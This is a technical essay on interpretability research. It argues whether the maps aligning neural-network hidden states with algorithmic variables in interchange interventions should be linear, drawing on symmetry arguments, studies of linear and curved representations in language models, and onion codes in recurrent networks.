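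The principle needs adapting for alignment maps. A probe stands in for the component that reads the network's state, whereas after an interchange intervention the network itself reads the edited state. The excess power is in the map, whose inverse determines that state and can build the algorithm's answer into it, as in the lookup-table construction. By analogy, a map should do no more computation than the component that reads the state next. A linear map meets this condition everywhere, but some modest non-linear maps would also meet it in front of an MLP.

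### Changes of basis that leave the function intact

A separate argument is that the same network can be described in different ways. Suppose we multiply everything that a transformer writes to the residual stream by an invertible matrix M, and multiply each matrix W that reads the stream by M⁻¹ on the right. Each state h becomes Mh, but the result of each read is unchanged, because (W M⁻¹)(M h) = W h. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that in attention, the queries, keys, values and attention weights all stay the same. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all the matrices that read from or write to the stream, across every layer, have to be changed together.

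Normalisation limits the choice of the matrix M. Before each reading, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation leaves that number unchanged, but stretching one axis changes it. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to run language models with 4-bit numbers, states that an orthogonal change of the stream leaves the model's output the same once neighbouring matrices have absorbed the learned scale of each coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that neighbouring matrices can absorb this step too, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

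Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked the result on a trained model by applying a random rotation to all its matrices. The test loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by less than retraining from a different random seed would.

A test of which algorithm a network carries out should give the same result for two sets of weights that compute the same function in the same way and differ only by a rotation of the stream. A test that searches only groups of neurons doesn't meet this requirement. In the two-neuron example, one network stores (x + y, x − y)/√2 and another stores (x, y), and both output xy. A test that swaps single neurons rejects the algorithm for the first network but accepts it for the second.

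The remedy is to choose a class of maps that is closed under the permitted changes. If φ is the map for the original network, the map for the rotated one is φ̃(h̃) = φ(M⁻¹h̃). It assigns the same coordinates to each input, every swap produces M times the original edited state, and the readers undo M. The IIA is therefore identical, provided that φ̃ also belongs to the class. Starting from the identity map and adding every map that closure requires gives exactly the orthogonal maps, the class that DAS searches. (RMSNorm also permits rescaling the whole stream by one number, but that makes no difference to a swap.)

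This symmetry is a good argument for moving from neurons to rotations, but it does not favour linear maps over non-linear ones. The class of all invertible maps is also closed under rotation, and so is any class of non-linear maps whose first step is a freely chosen rotation.

At the last layer, the minimum may be higher. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that when separate models behave identically, their final-layer states differ only by an invertible linear map plus a constant, under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases. The constant cancels in a swap, because only the difference between source and base matters. A claim meant to hold for every model with that behaviour should therefore hold under any invertible linear change, including those that alter angles. The result covers only the final layer, where the unembedding fixes how states relate to outputs, and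 not the middle layers that researchers usually study.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the coordinate axes may matter in those weights even if the model could compute the same function without relying on them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a clear case of this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if features lay in random directions. They suspect the cause is the Adam optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed just as well and had no such outliers in the stream.

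Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept that the geometry of a trained network is a fact about that network. They argue that a property which varies between equivalent sets of weights belongs to the weights and the training procedure rather than to the function. A broader claim needs evidence that the property recurs across random seeds and training runs. A match found with single neurons may therefore be real, but it needs this check before it supports a claim about networks of that kind.

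*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises doubts about defining interpretability through symmetry, because it is often unclear what goes wrong in practice when a method breaks a symmetry, and because a preference for symmetries that people find natural may hide structure that matters to how the model works. The two-neuron example and attention keys each provide a concrete failure in response to the first doubt. The second has less force here because the architecture fixes the permitted changes.

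### Why the reading site matters

The permitted changes depend on where the researcher reads the state. An attention score is the product qᵀk of a query and a key. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix Λ, and W_K by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every score the same:

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk.

This operation leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it places no condition on maps of the residual stream. The queries and keys do change, and Λ need not preserve their lengths or angles. For example, if Λ doubles the first coordinate of each query, the first coordinate of each key halves. The attention scores stay the same, but the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are not perpendicular.

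At these sites, an orthogonal map for one set of weights can correspond to an oblique map for another set that computes the same function. The network's function then provides no basis for requiring perpendicular blocks, and a search limited to orthogonal maps could accept an algorithm for one set of weights and reject it for the other.

Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A permitted change must then commute with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that, if every pair rotates at a different rate, the only permitted changes rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* (2026) considers only rotations and finds the same structure without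 the rescaling. Because different pairs can be rescaled by different amounts, the angles between keys can still differ between equivalent networks.

This has practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, discards stored keys according to the angles between them. Yao and colleagues note that two equivalent sets of weights can make it discard different tokens. They propose comparing keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other,

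d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂),

where E denotes the average over the queries that occur. This distance is the same for all equivalent weights.

Values are simpler because a head only averages them and multiplies the result by W_O, so W_O can undo any invertible linear change to them. *GaugeQuant* uses this for rotations. It also notes that a rotation of an MLP's activations cannot be fully absorbed into the weights. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before it gives a different result from mixing them afterwards.

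| Where the state is read | Changes that leave the function intact | What the class of maps should include |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, scales absorbed | Rotations and reflections | All orthogonal maps |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible linear change, undone on the other side | All invertible linear maps |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and rescaling of each pair | At least these changes, which orthogonal maps do not cover |
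| Values | Any invertible linear change | All invertible linear maps |
| MLP activations | In general, reordering the neurons | Any choice of neurons |

In the last row, symmetry gives no reason to look beyond individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons, though superposition can still prevent this. A researcher who wants to use a rotation there needs evidence that the features are spread over several neurons.

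### Where the linear picture breaks down

The formula for a swap left out normalisation. With RMSNorm, a reader receives W h divided by the root mean square of h, and a swap can change that root mean square. In the earlier example, it is about 2.24 for the base (1, 3) and about 3.54 for the edited state (4, 3). The reader's input therefore goes from −0.45 to 1.41, rather than from −1 to 5 as in the simple formula. The swap also changes the input to a second reader with weights (0, 1), from 1.34 to 0.85, even though the swapped coordinate has zero weight there.

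A linear swap can thus disturb components that put no weight on the swapped block. The effect is large here because the block is half the state. If a swap raises the squared length of a large state by 1%, readings from the rest of the state shrink by only about 0.5%. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues treat normalisation as a fixed linear step followed by multiplication by one positive number, which cannot change a reading's sign or the ratio between two readings. The linear picture is therefore still a good approximation when blocks are small, and researchers can check it by comparing the state's length before and after the swap.

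Attention poses a greater difficulty. If the swap takes place at one position and the query comes from another, the score is a fixed query times W_K h′, which is linear in the edited state apart from normalisation. But a position can also attend to itself, and then both factors come from the same state:

score = hᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h.

An attention head can directly use a variable that no linear map isolates, because its score multiplies a query by a key. In the code h = (x, xy), x and y are each 1 or −1 and have no separate linear blocks. If the query is the first neuron and the key is the second, the score is x · xy = y. If the only other position has a score of 0, the head gives its own position a weight of 0.73 when y = 1 and 0.27 when y = −1. All four states have the same length, so normalisation does not interfere.

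An MLP can do something similar with length. Suppose a plane within the state holds two variables, r as the length of a vector and θ as its angle, so that the coordinates are (r cos θ, r sin θ). No single direction carries r, because the projection onto any direction also depends on θ. But eight neurons can have weights that point in evenly spaced directions around the plane, with each neuron outputting the projection onto its direction if that is positive and zero otherwise. The sum of their outputs lies between 2.41r and 2.61r whatever the angle, so one MLP layer recovers r to within about 4%. More neurons would reduce the error.

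A linear swap of the whole plane replaces both the length r and the angle θ, but no linear swap can replace r alone. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 2), the correct result is (2, 0), which has the source's length and the base's angle. Swapping the whole plane gives (0, 2), swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), and swapping the second gives (1, 2). Other linear blocks fail for the same reason as in the code (x, xy), since states with the same r can have different coordinates along any direction. A map to polar coordinates performs the swap correctly.

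Gradient descent can produce such codes, at least in networks other than transformers. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction stores a symbol and its magnitude stores the symbol's position.

### From a linear first step to a whole variable

Starting with a matrix product does not restrict what a component can compute. If the matrix is invertible, it preserves all the information in the state, and later layers can compute any function of the state that their size allows. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its input matrix can preserve all of that information.

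A firmer conclusion is possible when the reading matrix W has few rows. Anything a component computes from W h depends only on the part of h in the row space of W, the subspace spanned by its rows. A query or key often has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream in a large model may have thousands. If later components use a variable only through one such reading, the architecture guarantees that a linear subspace of at most 128 dimensions contains everything about the variable that can affect the output, even if the variable is encoded non-linearly. The subspace may also contain other variables, in which case swapping its contents will change them too.

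The conclusion is stronger at the unembedding. Apart from normalisation, the difference between two tokens' logits is the dot product of h with the difference between their rows of W_U. So when the variable is the choice between two fixed answers, and the researcher intervenes just before the output, a single direction determines which answer has the higher logit.

In earlier layers, where researchers usually look for intermediate variables, the argument for linear codes is that they take fewer neurons to read. A single neuron can respond to a variable that lies along a direction, while reading r even roughly from the polar code takes eight. Training may therefore favour linear codes for variables that many components need. A linear code saves fewer neurons when only one head or MLP uses the variable, so the architecture gives weaker grounds for expecting a linear map to isolate that variable.

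## Does the evidence on encoding favour linear maps?

The design of transformers gives some reason to expect linear codes, but only experiments can show which codes training produces. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the linear representation hypothesis, a name researchers use for claims of very different strength. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 149 new papers using the term in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They found that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it.

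### Which version a linear alignment map needs

Lewis Smith (2024) separated a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because its defenders can always reply that a feature not represented as a direction was not one of the "some". An alignment map doesn't need the strong version to be true, but the weak version isn't enough, because it could be true even if the variables under study were all exceptions.

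Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) distinguished three more versions. They considered pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen".

- In the subspace version, the differences between the members of all such pairs lie in one shared subspace.
- In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from the hidden state.
- In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept.

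Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles unifies the three versions for concepts with two values, at the model's final layer. Elsewhere, one version can hold where another fails. None of the three quite meets the requirements for an alignment map.

Suppose one coordinate is 0 when a variable is true, and either 1 or −1 when it is false. A linear probe fails because no single threshold separates 0 from both 1 and −1. A swap still works because it copies the coordinate whatever its value. The measurement version is therefore not necessary for a swap to work.

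The other two versions are not sufficient. Suppose a network stores two digits, a and b, in a single number,

h = a + b/10,

so that 3 and 7 give 3.7. Changing a from 3 to 5 always adds 2, and changing b from 7 to 4 always subtracts 0.3. The subspace and intervention versions both hold for each digit. But the state has only one dimension, so no linear map can give each digit its own block.

A linear alignment map requires the variables of the algorithm being tested to occupy separable linear subspaces at the layer being studied. A subspace may have several dimensions, and the values may form any shape inside it. This claim is about particular variables at a particular layer, and Lee and colleagues recommend making every claim of linearity this specific. They ask researchers to name the model, the location, the feature and the set of inputs. They also ask researchers to say whether they are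 claiming that a linear function can recover the feature, which a probe can test, or that the network uses it, which requires an intervention to test.

### Why training might produce linear codes

The best-known theory, by Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024), concerns the last hidden state, where the difference between two tokens' logits is a linear function of the state. Jiang and colleagues treat text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and argue that the softmax over these logits and the cross-entropy loss favour a consistent direction for each concept.

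The theory covers only the state that the unembedding takes as input. Researchers usually look for an algorithm's intermediate variables in earlier layers, where experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which linear probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. They add that reports of non-linear codes come most often from the last layer, where the theory should apply best, and list this mismatch as an open problem.

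Yang, Saxe and Latham (*How are linear representations learned?*, 2026) tracked linear structure during training. They studied a network with one hidden layer and data with two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measured how the average hidden state shifts from circles to squares, once among red examples and once among blue ones. Their score, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts, so α = 1 means that changing the shape moves the average state in the same direction for both colours.

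In the codes from earlier sections, x and y are each 1 or −1. If the network stores (x, y), then y scores 1. If it stores (x, xy), changing y moves the state in opposite directions for the two values of x, so y scores −1.

In general, part of the state's variation follows shape alone and part follows the product of shape and colour, with each concept coded as 1 or −1. Let ν be the strength of the product part divided by the strength of the shape part. Under the symmetry that Yang and colleagues assume,

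α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

For a network without non-linear activation functions, they solved the whole course of training exactly. The score ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out)),

where ν_in and ν_out are the same ratio for the inputs and for the targets that the network learns to produce. With ν_in = 1 and ν_out = 1/4, for example, the final score is 1/3. If the targets contain no product part, the score reaches 1 whatever the inputs look like. A linear network therefore learns a linear code for a concept when the task keeps that concept separate from the other one. Adding layers moves the final score closer to that of the targets.

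Non-linear activation functions weaken this result in two ways. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, applying the activation function never moves the score further from zero. The proof covers the S-shaped error function and the ReLU family (functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and shrink negative ones or set them to zero). The activation function also affects what the network learns. With ReLU, targets that keep the concepts apart no longer guarantee a score of 1. Under some further assumptions, the score reaches 1 only if ν_in is at most 1, and it falls towards −1 as ν_in grows. A ReLU network can therefore learn a code like (x, xy) if the product is much more prominent in its inputs than the concept itself.

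Yang and colleagues found that the weakening was small in the one language model they tested, Gemma 4 E2B. They took 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 translated word pairs for each, and measured how consistently a change of language shifted the final hidden state. They then removed the non-linear function from the MLP just before that state. The shift became more consistent for all 18 language pairs, and linear probes generalised at least as well for 17 of them, but the probes' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

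A high α is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear alignment map. If a network stores (x, y, xy), then y has an α of 0, but swapping the second coordinate still works as long as later layers read y from there and ignore the third. In the code a + b/10, each digit has an α of 1, but no linear map separates the two digits. The theory therefore explains why a concept often shifts the state in a consistent direction, but leaves open whether several variables end up in separate subspaces.

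### Variables that linear maps have located

The clearest example of an encoding that looked non-linear but turned out to be linear comes from a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The model predicts the next move without being shown the board. An early study concluded that it represents the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to classify pieces as black or white, and Lee and colleagues give their accuracy as 62–75%. When the probes instead classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy at the fourth layer reached 99%.

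The two descriptions are related by a product. Let c be the colour of a piece, t the player whose turn it is and m whether the piece belongs to that player, each coded as 1 or −1. Then m = ct and c = mt. If the network has linear codes for m and t, colour is a product of two stored variables, so it has no linear subspace of its own. This is the code (x, xy) again, with t as x and c as y.

The Othello result illustrates that a failed search for a linear code does not show that the code is non-linear. But the linear hypothesis can become too easy to defend, since after any failure a researcher can look for another description that works. In this case the new description was independently plausible because the model predicts moves for both players and the same rules apply to each. For an alignment map, replacing "black" with "mine" changes the algorithm under test, so the new algorithm must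 be tested separately on new pairs of inputs.

Linear methods have located many kinds of variable in language models. Geiger and colleagues list work on arithmetic, abstract reasoning, sentiment, the binding of names to attributes, factual recall, truthfulness and grammar. The survey by Lee and colleagues adds the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books and political perspective. The strength of the evidence varies, since some studies only read a variable with a probe while others change it and observe the effect.

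*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives some of the strongest interventional results. It uses DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to find subspaces at the last token for the starting month, the number to add and the answer in questions like "what month is six months after August?". It does the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input of a cyclic question gave the predicted output in more than 95% of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the rate for swapping the answer reached 100%. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096 in the hidden state.

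The sharp change within a single layer makes these results more convincing, because a linear map flexible enough to fit anything would have succeeded both before and after the MLP. The change also shows why researchers who claim linearity have to specify the layer.

Other tests have had mixed results. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Park and colleagues did not find a linear code for the relation between a word for a part and the word for its whole. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that, in two language models, a linear function could predict the hidden state for a capital from the hidden state for its country. The same approach failed for companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both relations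 well. It tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data.

The failure for chief executives shows that a linear function cannot compute the executive from the company. This is weaker evidence against linear alignment maps than it may seem, because the model could still compute the executive's identity nonlinearly and then store it in a linear subspace.

### Circles and curves inside a linear subspace

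Many reported counterexamples contradict only the claim that every concept is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They found the circles by grouping similar directions and plotting what each group contributed to the hidden states.

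Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. Points on a circle cannot be split into independent parts, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. But a circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues describe these features as linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them. A linear alignment map needs a block of at least two dimensions for a circle, and a few more for the spirals that other researchers have reported for numbers.

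*Arithmetic in the Wild* later found that Llama-3.1-8B does not use the circle of months to add months. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It represents the sum n by points on several circles,

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

with periods T such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal arithmetic. Just 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, carry out the addition for all four kinds of question. At the last token, the researchers could not reliably find the circle for the answer before layers 22–25, although swaps of the answer already worked at layer 18.

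The researchers swapped hidden states from month questions into ordinary sums, using the subspaces that DAS had found for the two kinds of answer. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum before its conversion to a month, such as 14, or that number plus 100. The state for 3 therefore differs from the state for 15, although both stand for March. The subspace fitted to "the answer month" contains a finer variable that determines the month. The match with the month algorithm still holds, because a value map can merge 3 and 15. But IIA on month questions alone would not have revealed what the model computes.

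Papers from 2026 extend the work on circles to other curves and surfaces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studies weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's output passed through the values in between, such as Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between distant values, and the outputs were on average 2.8 times further from the model's natural outputs than those along the curve.

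If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the point halfway between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Linear steering fails here because its straight path passes through this point. An interchange intervention avoids the point because it copies Thursday's own coordinates into the block. The failure of steering therefore has no bearing on whether a linear map can isolate the weekday. In fact, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all these curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace.

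Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours, and moving between values changed the model's output smoothly. They describe a hidden state as a sum of points,

h = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ,

where each pᵢ lies on its own curved surface and each surface lies in its own low-dimensional flat subspace, possibly shifted away from the origin. They adopt this description as a model to reason with and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. If a network did, and the subspaces were independent of one another, a linear map could isolate each concept however curved its surface was. With too many concepts for the available dimensions, the subspaces overlap and some may be impossible to read separately.

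Curvature causes more trouble when two variables share one surface. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, with one word for each square. The model's hidden states formed a dome-shaped sheet that preserved the layout of the grid. Moving along the sheet changed the row while leaving the column nearly the same, or the reverse. Suppose the sheet were a perfect dome with coordinates

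(a, b, √(R² − a² − b²)),

where a depends on the row, b on the column and R is the dome's radius. A linear swap of the first coordinate would change the row, but it would also leave the third coordinate at a height that no longer fits. Whether the swap works depends on how later layers treat that mismatch. The experiment compared paths across the sheet and did not search for separate linear blocks, so it doesn't settle the matter.

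There is good evidence that hidden states encode clock time almost entirely outside the plane that encodes weekdays. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "early" and "late" move a weekday's hidden state towards the day before or after, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with sentences giving 22 clock times on each of the seven days. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Clock time shifted the state within the plane by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock time.

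Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's state along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. A change of the same size along the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the circle's plane, moved the prediction by one to two hours. Day and time therefore have nearly separate linear subspaces, both in where the information lies and in how the model uses it.

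The same paper found that the circle behaves like seven separate states. When the researchers moved the layer-2 state around the circle at constant speed, the layer-28 state changed little near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary web text, the hidden states clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Changing the surrounding text shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle. This is close to what a linear map requires, since the context adds its own contribution without changing the arrangement of the days.

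### When two variables share the same lines

The clearest case of a code that no linear map can split comes from small recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single hidden vector, which must hold the whole sequence before the repetition begins. The algorithm's variables are the symbols at each position.

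The smallest networks gave each symbol a direction and each position a scale. In simplified form,

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …,

where eⱼ is the vector for the symbol at position j and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ shrink quickly. If the same symbol appears twice, the network adds the same direction twice with different lengths. The code a + b/10 is a one-dimensional example.

The network decodes the sequence by peeling off one symbol at a time, so the researchers call this an onion representation. The output step picks the symbol with the largest contribution. The network then receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts its contribution from the hidden state, which leaves the second symbol's contribution as the largest. This is like reading the 3 in 3.7, subtracting it and then reading the 7.

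Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention. The first used a version of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for the symbol at each position. The second looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed an onion code and replaced one symbol with another by adding

sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

to the hidden state, with learned scales and symbol vectors. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the whole intended sequence.

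| Hidden dimensions | Single-symbol subspaces | Symbol-pair subspaces | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, both linear searches failed almost completely. This is probably not due to a weakness of DAS, because DAS succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input. Enlarging the subspace does not help, because the positions share the same directions, and a subspace that contains one symbol also contains parts of the others. The full hidden state contains the whole sequence, but swapping all of it replaces every symbol at once.

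Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. A separate direction for every symbol at every position would require about 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30, which it reuses at a different scale for each position. Networks with enough dimensions learned linear subspaces, for pairs of symbols at medium sizes and for single symbols at larger ones.

The last column of the table is a reason for caution about inferring a network's code from a successful intervention. The onion edit worked 94% of the time in the largest network, where a linear map worked every time. The paper suggests that this is because, in networks of every size, the gates that let new symbols into the hidden state start open and close in order as the sequence comes in. The large networks close them sharply, one group of dimensions after another, but the onion edit's learned scales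 can imitate this closely enough for the edit to work.

A description by Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, helps to relate the linear codes to the onion code. They treat a hidden state as a set of roles, such as "second position" or "subject", each with a filler, such as "7" or "chef". Every role and every filler has a vector. The state is a linear function of

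f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ,

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of one number from the filler vector f and one from the role vector r. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear operation can extract the filler of any one role. Provided the final linear step loses no information, each role then has its own linear subspace. The simplified onion code has the same form, but its role vectors all lie on one line and differ only in length, so this condition fails.

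Zhang and McCoy fitted this form to three language models, using sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the final full stop, and more than 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors. This is moderate support for additive codes in language models, though the sentences were simple enough for the researchers to specify the roles in advance.

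Language models may have less need for onion codes than these recurrent networks. A transformer can attend to the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it need not compress a sequence into one vector. An onion code also gives access to items only in order, which would be awkward for a component that needs the fifth item directly. However, Csordás and colleagues, who did not test transformers, point out that large language models represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, which could create the same pressure to compress.

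### The search for a non-linear variable in a language model

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The curved codes reported since do not contradict this. Wurgaft and colleagues worked inside a linear subspace, Bhalla and colleagues assume one for each concept, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* located its variables with linear maps.

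*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* comes closest to a counterexample. With a one-dimensional block, a non-linear map controlled whether two language models refused requests far more effectively than a linear map trained the same way. This rules out a single direction at the chosen place, at least for that training method, but not a linear subspace with more dimensions, which the paper doesn't report testing. The weekday circle would produce the same pattern, because one direction cannot separate its seven points in order, while a non-linear map can turn their angle into a single coordinate.

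A flexible map can itself create an effect that reflects little about how the network stores a variable, as the earlier experiments on untrained networks showed. However, the non-linear map in the new paper worked well only in the middle layers, so it could not produce the effect in every layer. The paper did not test whether the map could change refusal while leaving a second variable fixed. That matters because linear maps fail on the code (x, xy) and the onion code only when there is a second variable to preserve.

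These papers therefore don't refute the statement by Geiger and colleagues, but the statement is limited evidence for linear maps because most searches have used methods that can only find linear codes. The positive results are better evidence. Linear blocks have repeatedly isolated variables in language models, sometimes with nearly perfect IIA, and several supposed exceptions needed only a second dimension or a different choice of variable. A linear block with several dimensions is therefore a sensible first choice for the residual stream of a language model. The evidence for linear maps is weaker in small networks that have to store many variables in one vector.

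A convincing counterexample to linear encoding would be a variable that the network demonstrably uses but that no linear subspace of any size can isolate on pairs of inputs that also differ in other variables. A non-linear map would have to isolate that variable on new pairs of this kind and fail to do so on an untrained copy of the network.

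## Does simplicity favour linear maps?

If a linear map and a non-linear map give the same IIA on the same network, whether Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits) favours the linear one depends on what "simple" means. A simple map could have few free parameters, a short description, or little capacity to carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Many people also expect simple maps to keep working on new inputs, which an experiment can check. Linear maps are not better than non-linear maps on every one of these criteria.

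### Counting free parameters

An orthogonal map of a d-dimensional state consists of d perpendicular directions of length one. The first direction has d − 1 free parameters, because fixing its length removes one of its d numbers. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves d − 2, and so on. The total is

(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 1 = d(d − 1)/2.

The table applies this to a state with 4,096 dimensions. Sutter and colleagues build their non-linear maps from the reversible layers, which here have 64 hidden neurons each.

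| Map of a 4,096-dimensional state | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Polar coordinates in a known plane | 0 |
| A single direction | 4,095 |
| One reversible layer | 264,256 |
| Eight reversible layers | 2,114,048 |
| Full orthogonal map | 8,386,560 |
| Full invertible linear map | 16,777,216 |

A rule that minimised parameters would sometimes choose a small non-linear map over a large linear one. A single direction needs very few parameters, but a full orthogonal map has about four times as many as eight non-linear layers, although a swap of one small block depends on far fewer of the orthogonal map's parameters. Polar coordinates add no parameters, because the formulas for length and angle are fixed, but they can swap a length while keeping the angle, which no linear map can do.

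The parameter count is also a poor measure of what a map can fit. The function sin(ωx) has one parameter, yet a suitable ω gives any chosen pattern of plus and minus signs on the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Conversely, a full orthogonal map has millions of parameters but cannot multiply two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues matched an untrained language model almost perfectly with eight reversible layers but not with a linear map, yet by the counts in the table the reversible layers would be a safer choice than a full orthogonal map.

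### Measuring the length of a description

Counting bits deals with the sine example, since fixing the signs of more points requires more digits of ω. It also brings the algorithm into the comparison. The quantity to minimise is

bits for the algorithm + bits for the map + bits for the outputs they fail to predict.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) proposes a similar test in philosophy. The paper defines an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from the physical system's states to an abstract machine's states, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. An interpretation must preserve what would happen under other conditions, and the paper then uses simplicity to choose between interpretations that do.

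This standard is demanding, as a rough calculation shows. The answers to a million interventions, with two possible answers each, contain at most a million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a single direction takes 65,520 bits, so it can save more bits than it takes to describe. A full orthogonal map takes about 134 million bits, far more than listing the answers would. A better code would shorten both descriptions, but linearity alone does not make a map short to describe.

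A measure of simplicity should count the length of the algorithm as well as the map, because one can always simplify the map by complicating the algorithm. In the extreme case, the proposed algorithm is the network itself, neuron by neuron, and the identity map gives a perfect match but explains nothing. The code (x, xy) is a milder case, since it needs a non-linear map if the algorithm's variables are x and y, but only a linear one if they are x and xy. Using x and xy gives a shorter description overall only if it lengthens the algorithm by less than it shortens the map.

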